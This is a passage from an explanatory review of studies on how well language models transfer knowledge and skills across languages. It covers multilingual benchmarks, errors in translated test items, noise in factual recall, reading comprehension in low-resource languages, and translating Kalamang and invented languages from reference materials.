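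The models were divided by knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, with January 2025 as the boundary. Some newer models were then moved into the older group where this made two straight lines fit the scores better. The HAT score estimates what percentage of its source-language pass rate a model keeps in other languages. On MGSMv2, the median HAT score was 90 in the older group and 97 in the newer one. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the medians were 75 and 93. No such improvement was found on ECLeKTic.

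This method can exaggerate progress, because it can remove models that haven't improved from the newer group. On MMLU-ProX-Lite it put Claude Opus 4.7, which has the latest cutoff of all, with the older models. Four of the seven that stayed in the newer group are versions of Gemini Flash. The researchers also report medians for a plain split by date:

| Test | Cutoff before January 2025 | Cutoff from January 2025 |
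|---|---|---|
| MGSMv2 | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 73.2 | 88.4 |
| ECLeKTic | 65.2 | 75.0 |

Newer models still score higher than older ones on mathematics and academic questions, and now on ECLeKTic as well. But most of the older models are small, so some of the difference may be due to size. One of the larger ones, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 82 on ECLeKTic, and the only newer model to beat it was Gemini 3 Flash. Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B are similar in size and come from the same developer. From the older to the newer, the HAT score rose from 77 to 85 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and from 64 to 69 on ECLeKTic, though the ECLeKTic increase is within the margins of error.

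Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60 on ECLeKTic without reasoning and 82 with it. At least 95% of the reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question, although the researchers didn't see the model translate whole questions first. This resembles the detour through English described earlier, but in written text. A drawback is that the reasoning was about 15% longer when the question was in a target language.

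Bajpai and colleagues call MGSMv2 and MMLU-ProX-Lite nearly solved, but they warn that the high scores could also come from contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. The original version of MGSMv2, the mathematics test, has been public since 2022.

### What ECLeKTic asks

In the other two tests, English is only assumed to be the source language. *ECLeKTic* separates source from target more cleanly, because each question comes from a Wikipedia article that exists in only one of the 12 languages. Each article had at least 100 views in 2023. For example, one question is about who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in German.

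Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human checkers removed questions about general knowledge, such as scientific facts, and made sure that each remaining question was clear without the article, which left 384 questions. The design assumes that a topic with no Hindi article has little written about it elsewhere in Hindi.

A low score on ECLeKTic doesn't always mean poor transfer. In Bajpai and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3 Flash answered 60.5% of questions correctly in the target languages, the highest of any model, but only 68.5% in the source language. Most of its errors in the target languages therefore come from facts that it can't reliably recall in any language.

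When Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, answered correctly in the source language, it also answered correctly in a target language 62.3% of the time. This rose to 70.0% when the prompt named the language the fact came from, and to 75.8% when the prompt gave the article's title in that language. In many cases, the model had evidently stored the fact but needed a hint to retrieve it.

### Errors in the test itself

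Some of the gap between languages previously found in mathematics came from the test itself. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, ran the original MGSM on eleven models. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French, even though French has far more text than Swahili.

One cause was that the program that marked the answers was written for English number formats, so it misread a French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand. Another was mistranslation. The German version of one problem asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English original asks how many are not. In another problem, "5 less" became "5 times less".

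The next table shows the effect of correcting these problems on three of the largest gaps:

| Model and language | Original test | Better reading of numbers | Corrected questions as well | Remaining gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 18.4 |

GPT-5's remaining gap in French is three questions. Gemma had scored so low in Bengali mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. GPT-OSS 20B still has a large gap in Swahili, so smaller models can do worse in another language even at school mathematics.

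The corrected questions may make the gap look a little too small. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, and repeated this until models could solve it. This could also have changed correct translations that models found hard. Reading the numbers correctly doesn't have this drawback, and that alone raised GPT-5's French score by ten points.

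Scores on the corrected questions still vary with the set-up. In Peter and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved at least 96.8% of them in every language, but in Bajpai and colleagues' test it averaged only 54.0% outside English. The two studies used different prompts and marked answers differently. A change of language can't explain the low score, because in Bajpai and colleagues' test the model did slightly worse in English than in the other languages.

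### Missing knowledge or noisier answers?

A model can give a wrong answer in a new language because it can't retrieve the fact, or because it is less certain of an answer it would usually get right. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that the second explanation accounts for most errors. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was founded. In Hindi, the source language, the model confidently gave the correct year, 1992. In other languages its answers varied much more, but centred on 1992 rather than spreading over several centuries.

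Their model of this uncertainty can be written as a formula. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i in the source language, its probability in the target language is

pᵢ^γ / Σ pⱼ^γ

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the sum covers every possible answer. A smaller γ makes the probabilities more even but keeps the answers in the same order.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time in the source language and divides the other 20% equally among nine wrong answers. The right answer is then 36 times as likely as any wrong one. With γ = 0.5, it is six times as likely in the target language, and accuracy falls to 40%. With 100 wrong answers instead of nine, accuracy falls to 17%. The same loss of certainty lowers accuracy more when there are more possible answers, which may be one reason why accuracy falls more on factual recall than on multiple choice.

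In both cases the right answer is still the most likely one, so it would win a vote over many of the model's answers. If a different answer were most likely in the target language, voting would make the disagreement clearer. Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models and found that combining more of them made the results in the source and target languages more alike. They estimate that noise explains about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and 95% on a multiple-choice test that mixes languages.

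The ECLeKTic estimate may be too high. It compares averages of the answers' numerical representations, and an average can be close to the truth even if few of the answers are right. For instance, the years 1984 and 2000 average 1992. When the researchers made Gemini choose the most likely token at every step, it always answered the question about Kreeda Bharti with 1986. They attribute this to a distortion caused by that setting, but removing the noise still doesn't always produce the right answer.

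Names seem to cause much of the uncertainty. Keeping a question's names in their source-language form removed 60% to 70% of the loss for Gemini 2.0 models. In the experiment described earlier, starting a model's reasoning with the original name removed only about a quarter of the gap between scripts, so the benefit may depend on the model and the method. But a name doesn't have to be common in the target language for models to answer correctly. Models answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in India, correctly in almost every language, although web pages mention it only in Hindi, English and Korean.

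If noise is the main cause, a low recall score is poor evidence that a model has failed to connect a fact with a new language. The model may have made the connection but still recall the fact unreliably, which is a problem for someone who asks only once. Piratla and colleagues limit their explanation to languages that are well represented in training.

### One article in eighteen languages

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on languages with much less text. Each model read an article in one of 18 languages and answered questions about it. The questions and answers were always in English, so the models never had to write in the other language. The articles came from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which human translators produce in many languages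 that most benchmarks leave out.

The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 (about 17%) lower across the 16 main target languages. The next table includes a smaller experiment in which the questions were also asked without any article.

| Language of the article | Loss compared with English | Gain compared with no article |
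|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.147 |
| Portuguese | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| Swahili | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Fon (Benin) | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Aymara (the Andes) | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua (Peru) | 0.120 | 0.016 |

A loss of 0.061 in Portuguese is surprisingly large for a language with plenty of available text. Part of the loss probably comes from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its exact words, which are likely to appear in the reference answer. When it reads the Portuguese version, it has to choose its own English words, and a good paraphrase may share fewer words with the reference.

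Results by question type support this explanation. The average loss was 0.242 on questions whose answers are stated directly in the text, where copying helps most. On questions with fixed answers, where wording makes no difference, accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points. In the 138 comparisons where people preferred one answer, they chose the one based on the language with more resources only 61.6% of the time.

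The extra loss compared with Portuguese is therefore a better guide to how difficult a language is. It averaged 0.016 across the 16 languages, but was between 0.043 and 0.059 for Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua. In these three languages, having the article hardly helped the models, although that result comes from only 36 questions and four models. Losses tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources. The researchers found no clear link between the size of the loss and either a non-Latin script or the number of tokens a text needs.

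Contamination doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was slightly larger for articles published after a model's knowledge cutoff (0.086) than for older ones (0.076). Familiar texts may therefore make the test look easier than it is. Developers have released stronger models since this study, so its scores may already be out of date.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

Even Fon and Aymara have some text online, so a stricter test uses a language with almost none and supplies everything the model needs in the prompt. The best-known example is Machine Translation from One Book, in which Tanzer and colleagues asked models to translate between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the test's materials as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences.

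A typical Kalamang sentence, "Bal se sor-at na", means "The dog ate the fish". Word by word, it is "dog / already / fish + (object) / eat". To translate a new sentence, a model has to find the words, work out their order and add endings such as "-at". It learned how to translate by training on other languages, but it has to learn Kalamang from the prompt. Its training doesn't cover Kalamang, so the test differs from a held-out pair as defined here, but this also largely rules out earlier practice at translating the language.

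Early models did fairly well but fell short of a person who didn't know Kalamang and used the same materials. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the grammar book had taught the models much. The book contains explanations and more than a thousand translated examples, so they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the explanations and the examples separately. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with a reference translation in words and short sequences of letters.

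| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but gave nearly the same scores as all of it. About 800 words of selected examples scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than the whole book. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models can use grammatical explanations effectively for translation.

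The explanations doubled the score compared with no material. But a word list alone did better, so the model may have benefited mainly from Kalamang words that the explanations mention. The test has only 100 short sentences, and the model is now old.

### Rules without example sentences

To test rules separately from examples, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented languages for *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. Their prompt contains a complete set of rules and no translated sentences. Each rule either pairs a word with its translation or gives the order of a phrase's parts in both languages. A program generates the correct translation, so the researchers can check whether the model's answer matches it exactly.

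GPT-5 translated short sentences almost perfectly when the grammar was very small, so a model can translate from rules alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand needed to describe a human language. Accuracy also fell for longer sentences, in part because they contain more words to get wrong. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 90% of five-word sentences completely right but only 36% of 50-word sentences.

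Changing the basic word order made almost no difference. Translation was harder when the target language had verb agreement and the source language didn't. It was also harder into Cyrillic than into Latin script, and harder still into Hebrew script. Translations into Hebrew with vowel marks were nearly always wrong. A change of script had little effect in the reasoning tests, but there the models already knew the languages and mostly had to give a number or choose an option.

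The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving a word untranslated. This helps reconcile the results with those of Aycock and colleagues. GPT-5 could follow the rules for word order but had difficulty finding the right words in a long prompt, and well-chosen examples make them easier to find.

Petty and colleagues also found that translations looked much better when measured by overlap than by exact matching. This is a reason for caution about *Speaking of Language* (2026), which describes translations into English from Kalamang and two other languages as "almost usable" based on overlap scores between 25 and 55.

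### Training a model to use reference books

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) treated translating with reference materials as a skill that a model could learn from some languages and apply to others. Their prompts contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar book. They trained small models on 11 languages in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct translation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning and translation, and was rewarded for how much the translation overlapped with the correct one.

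The table gives overlap scores out of 100 for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Romansh is a group of related languages in Switzerland, and the last column includes Kalamang, Wolof and Guaraní.

| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Other Romansh varieties | Kalamang | Average of five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 32 | 26 | 18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60 | 55 | 29 | 9 |
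| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 48 | 35 | 27 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best for Romansh but halved the average score in the unrelated languages. The model had apparently learned a lot about Romansh but become worse at using the materials for other languages. Reinforcement learning improved scores in both Romansh and the unrelated languages, so at least part of what the model learned did not depend on the training languages. This is some of the better evidence that a model can learn a skill and apply it to a new language, because the model had no other training in Kalamang to rely on.

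An overlap score of 35 is still low, and a model can raise it by including the right dictionary words without getting the grammar right. Future results on Kalamang will also be harder to interpret because the grammar book is freely available online and newer models may have been trained on it, a problem that doesn't arise with invented languages.
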